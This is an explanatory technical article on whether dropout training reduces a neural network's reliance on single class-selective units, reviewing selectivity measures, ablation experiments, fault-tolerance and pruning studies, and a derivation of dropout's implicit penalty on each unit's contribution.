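# Dropout and reliance on single highly selective neurons in trained classifiers

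## Units, selectivity, ablation and dropout

Dropout is a way of training neural networks that randomly switches off some of the network's internal neurons at every training step, so the rest have to produce the answer without them. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidental details of its training examples and then do badly on new ones. Dropout also seems to guard against depending on any single neuron. Trained image classifiers often contain neurons that respond strongly to one class of image and weakly to the rest, and it is natural to suppose that the network depends on them to recognize that class.

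### Hidden layers and units

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The hidden layers lie between the input and the output. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every output of the layer below by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common activation function is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) uses a small network of this kind for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and ten outputs.

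A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network applies each filter at regular steps across the image, producing a grid of activations called a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs. AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012, has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in its first layer and moves them four pixels at a time. Its last two hidden layers, fc6 and fc7, are fully connected and have 4,096 neurons each.

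All positions in a feature map share one set of weights, so the counterpart of a fully connected neuron is the whole map rather than a single position. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) call both the neuron and the map "units", as do later studies of convolutional networks. Morcos and colleagues also use a broader term, "direction", for either one unit's activation or a fixed weighted sum of several units' activations.

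### Measuring class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues adapted their class selectivity index from neuroscience. For each class, they average a unit's activation over all test images of that class, and for a feature map they first average over its positions. The index is then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes. It runs from 0, for a unit with the same average response to every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for one class only.

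In an invented classifier with ten equally common classes, unit A has an activation of 5 for every cat and 0 for everything else, so its index is (5 − 0)/(5 + 0) = 1. Unit B has an activation of 2 for every image from five of the classes and 0 for the other five. Its highest class mean is 2 and its mean over the other nine classes is 8/9, so its index is (2 − 8/9)/(2 + 8/9), or about 0.38.

By that measure B is much the less selective unit, yet it carries more information about the class. Mutual information, which Amjad and colleagues compute for each unit, is the reduction in uncertainty about the class that comes from knowing the unit's activation:

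I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

Here Y is the class, T is the activation sorted into a few bins, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Amjad and colleagues found that two bins, zero and positive, were enough for their ReLU networks. Unit B splits the classes into equal halves, so it provides 1 bit. Unit A separates one class from the other nine and provides 0.47 bits. The gap widens as classes are added. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a unit that detects one of them perfectly provides only about 0.011 bits. Amjad and colleagues therefore added Kullback–Leibler selectivity, a measure that is high for specialized units. It compares the distribution of a unit's outputs within each class to its distribution over all images, and keeps the largest divergence.

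| Measure | Unit A (one class) | Unit B (five classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Mutual information | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Kullback–Leibler selectivity | 3.32 bits | 1.00 bit |

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class scores low on their index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information. For example, a unit whose ten class means rise evenly from 1.0 to 1.9 puts all ten classes in order but scores only 0.15. The index also requires non-negative activations, which ReLU guarantees. A "dead" unit, one that is never active, counts as 0, so a low score can mean a broad response or no response.

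The index can also overstate selectivity. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a unit that responds to just ten cat images and is silent for all others. It scores a perfect 1, although it misses nearly every cat. An alternative measure, precision, takes the images that activate a unit most strongly and calculates the share that belong to the most common class among them. The same unit has a precision of 0.11 over its top 1,000 images.

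The problem also occurs in real units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several selectivity measures on AlexNet. About two-thirds of the fc7 units they examined, 1,487 of 2,239, had an index above 0.9. One unit in fc6 scored 0.92 for Monarch butterflies, yet 72 of the butterfly images, 5.8 percent, did not activate it at all. At the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest, more than 99 percent of the images above it showed something else. That percentage is so high partly because Monarchs made up only 1,241 of some 720,000 images, so even a modest rate of false alarms would outnumber them. But the index compares averages, and the unit's average activation over the other 999 classes stays small when most of their images don't activate it, even if thousands do. Gale and colleagues found no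 hidden unit in AlexNet with a local code, in which the activations for one class do not overlap with those for any other.

A high selectivity index means that a unit responds more strongly on average to one class than to the others. The unit may still be an unreliable detector of that class, and the network may not use the unit at all.

### Removing units from a trained network

Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit. The experimenter fixes the unit's activation in a trained network to a constant, usually zero, and, without retraining, measures how much performance falls. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set the unit's weights and bias to zero, which also makes its activation zero in a plain ReLU network.

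The measured effect of ablating a unit depends on whether one looks at overall or per-class accuracy. In a classifier with 365 equally common classes, a single class can lose 50 percentage points of accuracy while overall accuracy changes by less than 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues therefore record the loss for each class separately and report the largest as the unit's max class accuracy drop.

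Redundancy is a harder problem. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them has little effect, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes the same effect in a recent image model, where some layers recompute part of their parameters for each input. Freezing those parameters in one layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points, but freezing them in all such layers together removed between a fifth and a third of what the layers contribute.

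Researchers usually measure reliance on single units by removing units cumulatively. Morcos and colleagues clamp a growing fraction of the units to zero, in random order, and plot accuracy against the fraction removed. This cumulative ablation curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network and must end at chance, which is 10 percent for ten equally common classes. A drop after the first tenth of the units indicates heavy reliance on single units, while a curve that stays flat until half are gone indicates little. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number. Morcos and colleagues plot training accuracy because some of their networks learned from randomly shuffled labels. Those networks can only memorize their examples, so their test accuracy is at chance even before any units are removed.

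Because the order is random, the experimenters repeat the procedure with several orderings and average the results. Averaging can hide sudden drops in individual runs. If one unit in a hundred is indispensable, removing ten at random includes it only one time in ten, so the averaged curve declines gradually even though each run drops sharply. Amjad and colleagues instead rank units by a property such as selectivity and remove the highest or lowest first, to test whether that property identifies the important units.

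The choice of constant also matters, because an implausible value can do damage beyond the loss of information. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Morcos and colleagues found that clamping feature maps to zero was significantly less damaging than clamping them to their average activation, so they used zero from then on. Amjad and colleagues also used zero in fully connected networks, but noticed a few cases in which the mean was slightly less damaging.

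*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that replacing an activation deletes the information it carried and may also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. If a zero from some unit normally means that an image contains no wheels, setting the unit to zero makes later layers treat every image as wheel-free. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because the expected damage from a randomly drawn value is an average of the damage done by constants, and so is at least as large as the smallest of them. In GPT-2-small, a language model, the damage under this optimal constant was only 11.1 percent of the damage under zero for the median component, and 33.0 percent of the damage under the mean. Most of the damage measured there with zero or the mean was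 therefore spoofing, and zero caused more of it.

That is the reverse of the result on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit. The butterfly unit in AlexNet outputs exactly zero for more than four-fifths of all images, and it may seldom output its own mean. The components Li and Janson tested, attention heads and whole processing blocks, have no such default value. The choice of replacement value can change a result greatly, so curves made with different replacement values are not comparable. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers, keeping one selected set of components and replacing all others preserved the model's prediction in 33 percent of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3 percent when they were values resampled from other inputs.

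*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that zeroing takes a network outside its normal range of activity unless training included some form of layer dropout or a similar procedure. The same reasoning applies to single units. A network trained with dropout has already encountered zeroed units during training, and this familiarity alone could explain some of its advantage in an ablation test.

### How dropout works

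The dropout rate d is the probability that a unit is switched off at a given step, and the keep probability is q = 1 − d. For each training image, the procedure works as follows.

1. Draw a random mask, with an independent value r for every unit: 1 with probability q, 0 with probability d.
2. Multiply each unit's activation y by its r, which silences the dropped units, and divide by q, which strengthens the survivors.
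3. Compute the prediction and its error with this "thinned" network, and use the error to work out the changes to the weights. Weights attached to a dropped unit get no correction from this image.
4. Throw the mask away and draw a new one for the next image.

At test time, no mask is applied and the full network is used. Dividing by q during training keeps each unit's average output the same as at test time. With q = 0.8, a unit whose activation is 4 passes on 5 in 80% of training steps and 0 in the rest, so the layer above receives 4 on average, as it does at test time. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, the fuller account of the method, do not rescale the activations in training and instead multiply the outgoing weights by q at test time. They note that the two versions are equivalent, given suitable learning rates and starting weights.

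A network with n units has 2^n possible thinned versions, all sharing the same weights, and the full network is used in place of averaging their predictions. Hinton and colleagues state that for a network with a single hidden layer and a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, the full network exactly matches the geometric mean of those predictions. In deeper networks the match is only approximate, though apparently good. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks per image to equal the full network's error rate.

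The best published result for a standard network on MNIST, without extra tricks, had been 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. In the first dropout experiments, dropping half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110. Not quite all of the improvement came from dropout, because Hinton and colleagues also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights.

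Dropout is meant to break up co-adaptation. In ordinary training, each weight changes in whatever way reduces the error given what all the other units are doing, so one unit can end up correcting the mistakes of another. Units that depend on each other in this way may fit the training set perfectly and fail on new images. Dropout removes units at random at each training step, so each unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to sexual reproduction, which keeps breaking up sets of genes that work well only together. They also compare it to conspiracies, since ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one plot that needs fifty.

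Srivastava and colleagues' direct evidence is a visual comparison of two networks with 256 hidden units, trained to reconstruct MNIST digits. Without dropout the individual units showed no recognisable pattern, while with q = 0.5 they appeared to pick out strokes, edges and spots. This supports the claim about co-adaptation, which is a unit's dependence on its neighbours, but pictures of features cannot show how much the network relies on any single unit. Srivastava and colleagues also considered that a network might withstand dropout simply by holding many copies of each unit, but dismissed this as a poor solution, by analogy with repeating a message over a noisy line.

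### Dropping activations or whole channels

In a convolutional layer, "switching off a unit" is ambiguous. Ordinary dropout draws a separate mask value for every position in every feature map. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, tried this in a network that locates human joints in photographs and found that it generally lengthened training without preventing overfitting. They attributed this to the strong correlation between neighbouring positions. When one activation is dropped, the one beside it supplies nearly the same value and weight correction, so dropout mainly slows learning.

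SpatialDropout draws one mask value per feature map and applies it to the entire map, so unlike ordinary dropout, it removes a feature from the whole image at once. *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) calls this channel dropout. For a layer of 64 maps with 8 × 8 positions each, ordinary dropout makes 4,096 independent draws and channel dropout makes 64.

Dropout in convolutional layers had already been useful before that. Srivastava and colleagues cut the error on a set of photographed house numbers from 3.02 to 2.55 percent by extending dropout from the fully connected layers to the convolutional ones. They attributed the gain to the noise it sent to the layers above, which is a different benefit from making the network independent of particular maps. The distinction matters because ablation experiments on convolutional networks remove whole maps. Channel dropout,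 unlike dropout on scattered activations, also removes whole maps during training.

### Does training by removal protect against removal?

The 2015 review *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* states that dropout can keep a network from becoming too dependent on any one neuron or small combination of neurons. This is plausible because dropout zeroes random units during training, much as cumulative ablation does afterwards. Morcos and colleagues noted this similarity and ran ablations on networks trained with dropout.

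Dropout resembles ablation, but it removes a fixed average fraction of units, often between a fifth and a half, whereas an ablation curve is measured by removing more and more units until none are left. Dropout also scales up the remaining units to compensate, which plain ablation does not do. A network trained with dropout could therefore work well without the usual fraction of its units and still fail soon after losing more. This leaves open whether training with random removal eliminates dependence on single units or only makes the network tolerate about as much removal as occurred in training.

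## Removing units from networks trained with dropout

The claim that dropout protects a network only up to a point comes from an experiment by Morcos and colleagues. They suspected that a network trained at dropout rate d would learn to cope with losing a fraction d of its units and no more, for example by keeping just enough copies of each unit's information. To test this, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout, then removed units in random order, well beyond the fraction dropped in training.

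### True labels and shuffled labels

Each network had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels of the digits, while others, the memorizing networks, learned completely shuffled labels.

Morcos and colleagues trained these networks for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training set), nearly eight times the 640 they used for their other MNIST networks. Dropout slowed learning of the shuffled labels, and higher dropout rates led to a worse final fit. After training, they measured training accuracy as they removed more and more units.

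Every network lost very little accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. For example, a network trained with a dropout rate of 0.2 could lose a fifth of its units with little effect, whether its labels were true or shuffled. Beyond the dropout rate, accuracy soon began to fall in the networks that had memorized shuffled labels. The networks trained on true labels were much less sensitive to further removal, and those trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 kept about as much accuracy as those trained with 0.3.

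The "point" is therefore sharp in memorizing networks and hard to see in ordinary ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded in general terms that dropout does not prevent over-reliance on single directions beyond the dropout rate used in training, but their evidence comes mainly from networks that had memorized shuffled labels. In ordinary networks, tripling that rate from 0.1 to 0.3 did not noticeably move the curves, as it should have if the rate set the limit there too.

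A sharp limit is at least plausible in layers this wide. Dropout removes each unit independently, so in a layer of 2,048 units the fraction removed hardly varies. With d = 0.1, it stays between 8 and 12 percent in more than 99 percent of cases. Training practically never removes 15 percent of such a layer, so the weights practically never adjust to a removal of that size. This could explain why the protection ends where it does, but not why the networks trained on true labels kept working when more units were removed than in training.

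### Memorization and fragility

The difference between the two groups fits a broader result in the same paper. Morcos and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, with varying fractions of the labels shuffled. In all three cases, networks that had to memorize lost accuracy faster under ablation. Morcos and colleagues proposed that storing unrelated examples uses more of a network's capacity than learning a shared pattern, so a unit picked at random is more likely to matter. The link also appeared when all the labels were correct. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in starting weights, data order and learning rate, the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks,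 covering 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the area under the ablation curve rose with test accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.914 (1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly). When Morcos and colleagues drew 48 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was among the best five 83 percent of the time, and its test accuracy averaged about one percentage point below the best. Reliance on single units therefore seemed to be a sign of poor generalization that could be measured without test data, and dropout seemed the obvious way to reduce that reliance.

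Dropout might also reduce reliance on single neurons indirectly, by making memorization harder. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, using several regularizers (methods for limiting overfitting) at many strengths. For each regularizer, they compared training accuracy on the random labels with validation accuracy on the real task. An ideal regularizer would lower accuracy on the random labels without affecting validation accuracy. Dropout, which they tried at rates from 0 to 0.9, came closest, ahead of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random noise added to the inputs or hidden units. It did even better combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them.

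But networks trained with dropout can still memorize. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a fully connected network on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 could fit random labels with a dropout rate of 0.5 in all their fully connected layers. This is compatible with the finding of Arpit and colleagues, who say that dropout controls the speed of memorization. The long training in the Morcos experiment also suggests an effect on speed.

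More recent work finds a similar effect in networks trained on true labels. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give every training image a second, random label and train a small extra output layer to predict it. This layer's errors do not affect the rest of the network. If the layer succeeds, the network's ordinary features must contain enough detail to identify individual training images. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, dropout lowered the accuracy of these predictions, as did weight decay.

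Becker and colleagues also suppressed memorization directly, by penalizing the network whenever the extra layer predicted correctly. This raised a transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 percent, but lowered the convolutional network's test accuracy on CIFAR-100, even when the penalty was weak. Some memorization apparently helps on some datasets, perhaps because the network has to store rare kinds of example individually. A regularizer that reduces memorization, and with it the reliance on single units, may therefore not improve accuracy.

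El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020) observed both effects of dropout, on memorization and on tolerance to removal, in an experiment in *AL2*. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 700 epochs with 75 percent of the labels wrong, and at intervals ablated increasing fractions of the last feature layer before the classifier. The table gives test accuracy and the area under the ablation curve, both out of 100, for a network with dropout and one without a regularizer.

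| Epoch | Test accuracy, dropout | Area, dropout | Test accuracy, no regularizer | Area, no regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 35.4 |
| 300 | 95.9 | 76.2 | 25.3 | 15.5 |
| 500 | 82.0 | 60.2 | 26.1 | 15.4 |
| 700 | 55.4 | 41.4 | 25.8 | 15.2 |

These areas are not directly comparable with those of Morcos and colleagues, who scored memorizing networks against the shuffled labels. El Helou and colleagues must have scored against the true labels, because at epoch 100 the dropout network had barely begun to fit the wrong labels and could not otherwise have reached an area of 81.7.

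Dropout delayed memorization by hundreds of epochs, and the network stayed robust to unit removal until it began to memorize, then became less robust. Between epochs 100 and 300, the area under the ablation curve fell by more than five points while test accuracy barely changed, so the change appeared in the ablation curve before it appeared in test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues saw something similar in an ordinary MNIST network, where the area began to drop when the training and test losses separated.

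Part of the later fall in area reflects lower accuracy before any units are removed. A rough correction is to subtract the 10 percent expected from guessing, then divide by the area under a flat curve at the level of test accuracy. After this correction, the dropout network retained about 83 percent at epoch 100. Memorization reduced this to about 69 percent by epoch 700, still above the 34 percent that the network without a regularizer retained at epoch 100.

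These results suggest that dropout affects reliance on single units both by training the network directly to tolerate missing units and by slowing the memorization that makes networks fragile. If a network memorizes anyway, only the direct effect remains, and in the Morcos experiment that effect ended soon after the fraction of units removed passed the dropout rate used in training. Both effects matter less in a network that has learned real patterns from true labels.

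### Gaps in the experiment

The Morcos experiment used dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.3 and did not include a network of the same width and training length with no dropout. The similar curves for true labels could therefore mean that even a little dropout gives all the protection available, or that networks this wide are robust on MNIST with or without it. A rate of 0.5, which the inventors of dropout used for hidden units, might also give different results.

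Morcos and colleagues tested dropout only in fully connected networks, although most of their other experiments used convolutional ones. Zhou and colleagues later applied channel dropout to a convolutional layer and found that removing any single unit lowered accuracy much less on the class it affected most. But the effect of removing single units does not show how fast accuracy falls as many units are removed.

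To test directions that do not line up with single units, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation. Memorizing networks were again more sensitive. Morcos and colleagues report no such test for the networks trained with dropout, which could in principle be robust to the loss of single units and still depend heavily on particular weighted sums of them.

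Plain ablation does not rescale the remaining units, which could also affect the result. When a fraction f of a layer's units is set to zero, the input to the next layer shrinks on average to 1 − f of its usual size, while the biases stay the same. Removing half the units from each of two hidden layers reduces the part of the output that depends on the image to roughly a quarter. Some of the drop in accuracy beyond the dropout rate used in training may come from this weaker signal rather than from lost information. Shrinkage alone cannot explain the gap between networks trained on true and shuffled labels, because it occurs in both, but memorizing networks may be more sensitive to it.

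A comparison by Amjad and colleagues suggests that shrinkage is not the main source of damage, at least for true labels. Replacing a unit with its mean activation keeps the average input to the next layer unchanged, so if shrinkage were the problem, this should do less harm than setting the unit to zero. In ReLU networks trained with dropout on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, using the mean did more harm, especially in the second hidden layer. In networks trained with weight decay instead, neither replacement was consistently better. This fits the idea that networks trained with dropout learn to tolerate zeros, so a curve measured by setting units to zero may make them look more robust to unit removal than they are.

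### Removing more than dropout did

Other experiments on MNIST support the finding for true labels. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017), a study of how many failed neurons a network can tolerate, included the missing comparison with a network trained without dropout. Networks trained with dropout had smaller output errors after neurons failed than that network did. The study also derives an upper limit on the error that failed neurons can cause. Measured errors were closer to this limit in networks trained with less dropout.

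Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) ran the most systematic test of removing units at rates above the training dropout rate, in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*. They trained networks with two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units on correctly labelled MNIST digits, then applied dropout again during testing, varying the training and testing rates independently. For each pair of rates, they averaged results over 20 training runs and 100 random masks per trained network.

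They located the breakdown by asking whether more training data still helped. The test loss, a measure of error that also counts how confident the network was, followed a power law in the number of training examples N:

loss ∝ N^α

α is negative when few units are removed, so more training data lowers the loss. It becomes positive once many units are removed, and networks trained on more data then do worse. Pan and colleagues treat this change of sign as the point where the network fails.

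Networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 broke down when about 0.6 of their units were removed, six times the fraction removed in training. To survive the removal of 0.7, a network needed a training rate of at least about 0.25, so raising the rate by 0.15 increased tolerance by about 0.1. In ordinary networks, tolerance therefore increases with the training rate, but breakdown occurs at removal fractions far above that rate. The slow increase also helps to explain why Morcos and colleagues saw so little difference between training rates of 0.1 and 0.3.

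Accuracy can fall considerably before the 0.6 boundary, while α is still negative, and the highest accuracies in these experiments occurred where both rates were low. The dropout procedure also rescales activations, so the boundary might be different for plain ablation.

A network trained with dropout may tolerate losing many units spread across its layers but fail when most of them come from one layer. Amjad and colleagues trained their MNIST networks at dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.4, then removed the units with the least information about the class first. Nearly all of these units were in the first layer, which had 100 units, and accuracy collapsed as the number removed approached 100. Removing the same number at random, which spreads the losses over all the layers as dropout does in training, did far less damage.

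### Hardware faults and later pruning

Engineers face the same question when parts of a system fail in use, or when they want to shrink a trained network without retraining it. They usually remove something other than hidden units, so their results are more relevant to the general principle than to the Morcos experiment.

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) tests how trained networks perform when they lose input sensors. The networks detect events such as small earthquakes from eight channels of data, and training switches off each channel with probability 0.2. Kurosawa then removed up to seven of the eight sensors and measured how well the detectors separated events from non-events. Simple detectors trained with channel dropout were robust to progressive sensor loss, and a more elaborate one with redundant internal pathways had no advantage over them.

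Robustness above the training rate means less here than in a wide hidden layer, because with only eight sensor channels the number switched off varies widely between examples. By the binomial formula, about one training example in 18 lost four or more sensors, so the network had already trained on examples missing at least half their input. About one example in 12,000 lost seven.

Sensor dropout, which removes input channels during training, gave some protection against noise that training never included. When Kurosawa added strong random noise to the signals, a detector trained with sensor dropout scored 0.899, while an otherwise identical one trained without it scored 0.603. This result doesn't show how the hidden units in the Morcos networks would have responded to noise, but it makes that missing test more interesting.

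Pruning research tries to choose the dropout rate according to how much of the network will later go. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, dropped whole layers of transformers during training so that they could later remove layers without further training. If a network has N layers and the user wants to keep r, the rate that makes the average training network the right size is

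d = 1 − r/N

The formula thus gives a rate of 0.5 for keeping 8 of 16 layers. In practice, Fan and colleagues found the networks more robust than the formula implies, and they used 0.2 throughout their experiments. They still recommended 0.5 for very small final networks, where higher rates worked better. Transformers trained without dropping layers performed poorly when pruned. Each transformer layer adds its result to a signal that also passes around it, so the signal can still get through when a layer is removed. A plain fully connected network has no such path around its layers.

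A network's tolerance for damage depends on its spare capacity as well as the dropout rate used in training. *Drop-Connect as a Fault-Tolerance Approach for RRAM-based Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2024) randomly removes individual connections during training to prepare networks for chips whose memory cells can become stuck at a wrong value. With 10 percent of cells faulty, two of the convolutional networks lost less than 2 percent accuracy. With 30 percent faulty, a third network, ResNet20, lost around 79 percent at its original width but only around 7 percent after being widened. If width also protects against the loss of whole units, the 2,048-unit layers in the Morcos experiment would have made ordinary networks look especially robust on a task as easy as MNIST.

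Training with a failure rate that matches the expected rate does not always give the best accuracy. In *ResiliNet*, Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split networks across several machines, added connections that carry data past a failed machine, and simulated machine failures during training. They tested three networks under three levels of failure, comparing a training rate matched to the expected failure rate with fixed rates of 5, 10, 30 and 50 percent. The matched rate gave the highest average accuracy in four of the nine cases. MobileNet, a convolutional network, did best with 30 percent under the two harsher levels. ResNet-18, also convolutional, generally did best with the matched rate or 5 percent.

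The higher rates also reduced accuracy when nothing failed. As the training rate rose from 5 to 50 percent, the accuracy of the intact ResNet-18 dropped from 91.9 to 85.8 percent. Yousefpour and colleagues recommend tuning the rate separately for each network. In the MNIST networks of Pan and colleagues, training rates above about 0.7 prevented effective learning, however much data the networks had.

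## The penalty dropout places on each unit's contribution

Dropout helps a network tolerate the removal of single units, partly because of the loss that training minimizes. Random masks make the output fluctuate from one training step to the next, which adds to the average error. The more the output depends on a unit, the more masking that unit adds to this error, so training to reduce the error also limits how much any one unit contributes.

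### Deriving the penalty

Take a network with one output and dropout on its last hidden layer only. Unit j has activation a_j and outgoing weight w_j, so it contributes c_j = w_j·a_j to the output. For a given image, the full network's output is the sum of these contributions plus a bias:

f = b + Σ c_j

During training, dropout multiplies each contribution by r_j/q, where r_j is 1 with probability q and 0 with probability d. This factor has mean 1, so the average output is still f. Its variance is 1/q − 1 = d/q. The masks of different units are independent, so the variances of the masked contributions add, and the variance of the output is (d/q) Σ c_j².

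The average squared distance between a random quantity and a fixed target y equals the squared distance of its mean from y, plus its variance. The expected loss under dropout is therefore

E[loss] = (f − y)² + (d/q) Σ c_j²

The first term is the ordinary squared error of the full network. The second is the dropout penalty, which is d/q times the sum of the squared contributions of the individual units. The multiplier d/q is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.43 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.5. Training never calculates the penalty explicitly, but the penalty appears when the squared error is averaged over the dropout masks.

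Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, prove this for networks of any depth, provided that dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. Their formula has an extra factor of ½ because they define the loss as half the squared error. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, give the version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and several outputs:

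penalty = (d/q) Σ ‖w_j‖² · mean(a_j²)

Here ‖w_j‖ is the length of unit j's outgoing weight vector, and the mean is over the training examples. The penalty is small if the unit is almost always inactive, even when its outgoing weights are large, or if those weights are near zero, even when the unit activates strongly.

### Sharing an output among units

Suppose the output should be 1 and a single unit supplies all of it. With d = 0.3, the output during training is 1/0.7, or 1.43, in 70 percent of steps and 0 in the other 30 percent. The squared errors are 0.18 and 1, and their mean over all steps is 0.43, which equals d/q.

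If k units share an output of size c equally, each contributes c/k, and the total penalty is (d/q)c²/k. The table gives the values for c = 1 and d = 0.3.

| Units sharing the output | Contribution of each | Penalty | Saving from adding one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

Dropout strongly favors sharing a contribution among units when one unit makes the whole contribution, but only weakly once several units share it. Adding a second unit reduces the penalty about 36 times as much as adding a ninth.

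Training can also lower the penalty by making the output smaller than it should be. The output that minimizes the total loss is c/(1 + d/(qk)), which is 0.70 for one unit and 0.95 for eight. Sharing therefore makes the full network more accurate as well as less dependent on each unit.

Dropout heavily penalizes opposing contributions. Two units that contribute 3 and −2 produce the same output of 1 as two units that contribute 0.5 each, but their squared contributions add up to 13 rather than 0.5. This supports the original claim that dropout breaks up co-adaptation, in which one unit corrects the errors of another.

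In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, Helmbold and Long (2016) question whether dropout prevents co-adaptation. They show that dropout can produce negative weights even when the correct output is the sum of the inputs, and argue that such weights are a form of co-adaptation. Arora and colleagues maintain that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. The two analyses cover different cases, because Helmbold and Long also apply dropout to the inputs and to every hidden layer, where the simple formula no longer holds.

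### The equalization theorem

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, work out what the penalty does to a whole layer. They study networks with one hidden layer of linear units, which pass on their weighted sums without a ReLU. They also assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and all have a mean square of 1. If unit i has incoming weights v_i and outgoing weights u_i, its mean squared activation is then ‖v_i‖², and the penalty becomes

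(d/q) Σ ‖u_i‖² ‖v_i‖²

Mianjy and colleagues call the product ‖u_i‖‖v_i‖ the unit's importance score. According to the equalization theorem, every hidden unit has the same score at the global optimum.

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of r numbers add up to at least the square of their sum divided by r, and they reach this minimum only when all the numbers are equal. Scores of 3 and 1 give 10, for instance, while scores of 2 and 2 give 8.
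2. A linear network can redistribute work among its units without changing its output. The network computes UVᵀx, where the columns of U and V are the outgoing and incoming weights. Multiplying both matrices by the same rotation Q gives UQQᵀVᵀx, which is the same function because QQᵀ is the identity.
3. For every function the network can compute, there is a set of weights with equal scores whose sum is also as small as possible. A network with unequal scores therefore always has a cheaper equivalent, and cannot be optimal.

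For linear autoencoders, which reconstruct their input using the same weights in both layers, Mianjy and colleagues prove that all hidden units have equal scores at every local optimum, however small the dropout rate. In their simulations of ordinary linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the variance of the scores fell steadily towards zero, and it fell faster at higher dropout rates within the tested range of about 0.09 to 0.5. The rate thus affects how quickly the scores become equal, but not whether they are equal at the optimum. This may be one reason why rates of 0.1 and 0.3 gave such similar ablation curves on correctly labelled MNIST digits, although those networks were nonlinear classifiers.

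Dropout penalizes each unit's contribution, while weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves its contribution and its dropout penalty unchanged, but can greatly increase the weight decay penalty. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, tested whether a penalty on squared weights could replace dropout in MNIST classifiers. They estimated the best-fitting strength of that penalty from networks trained with dropout, then retrained the networks with the penalty instead. The retrained networks did not reach the test performance of those trained with dropout.

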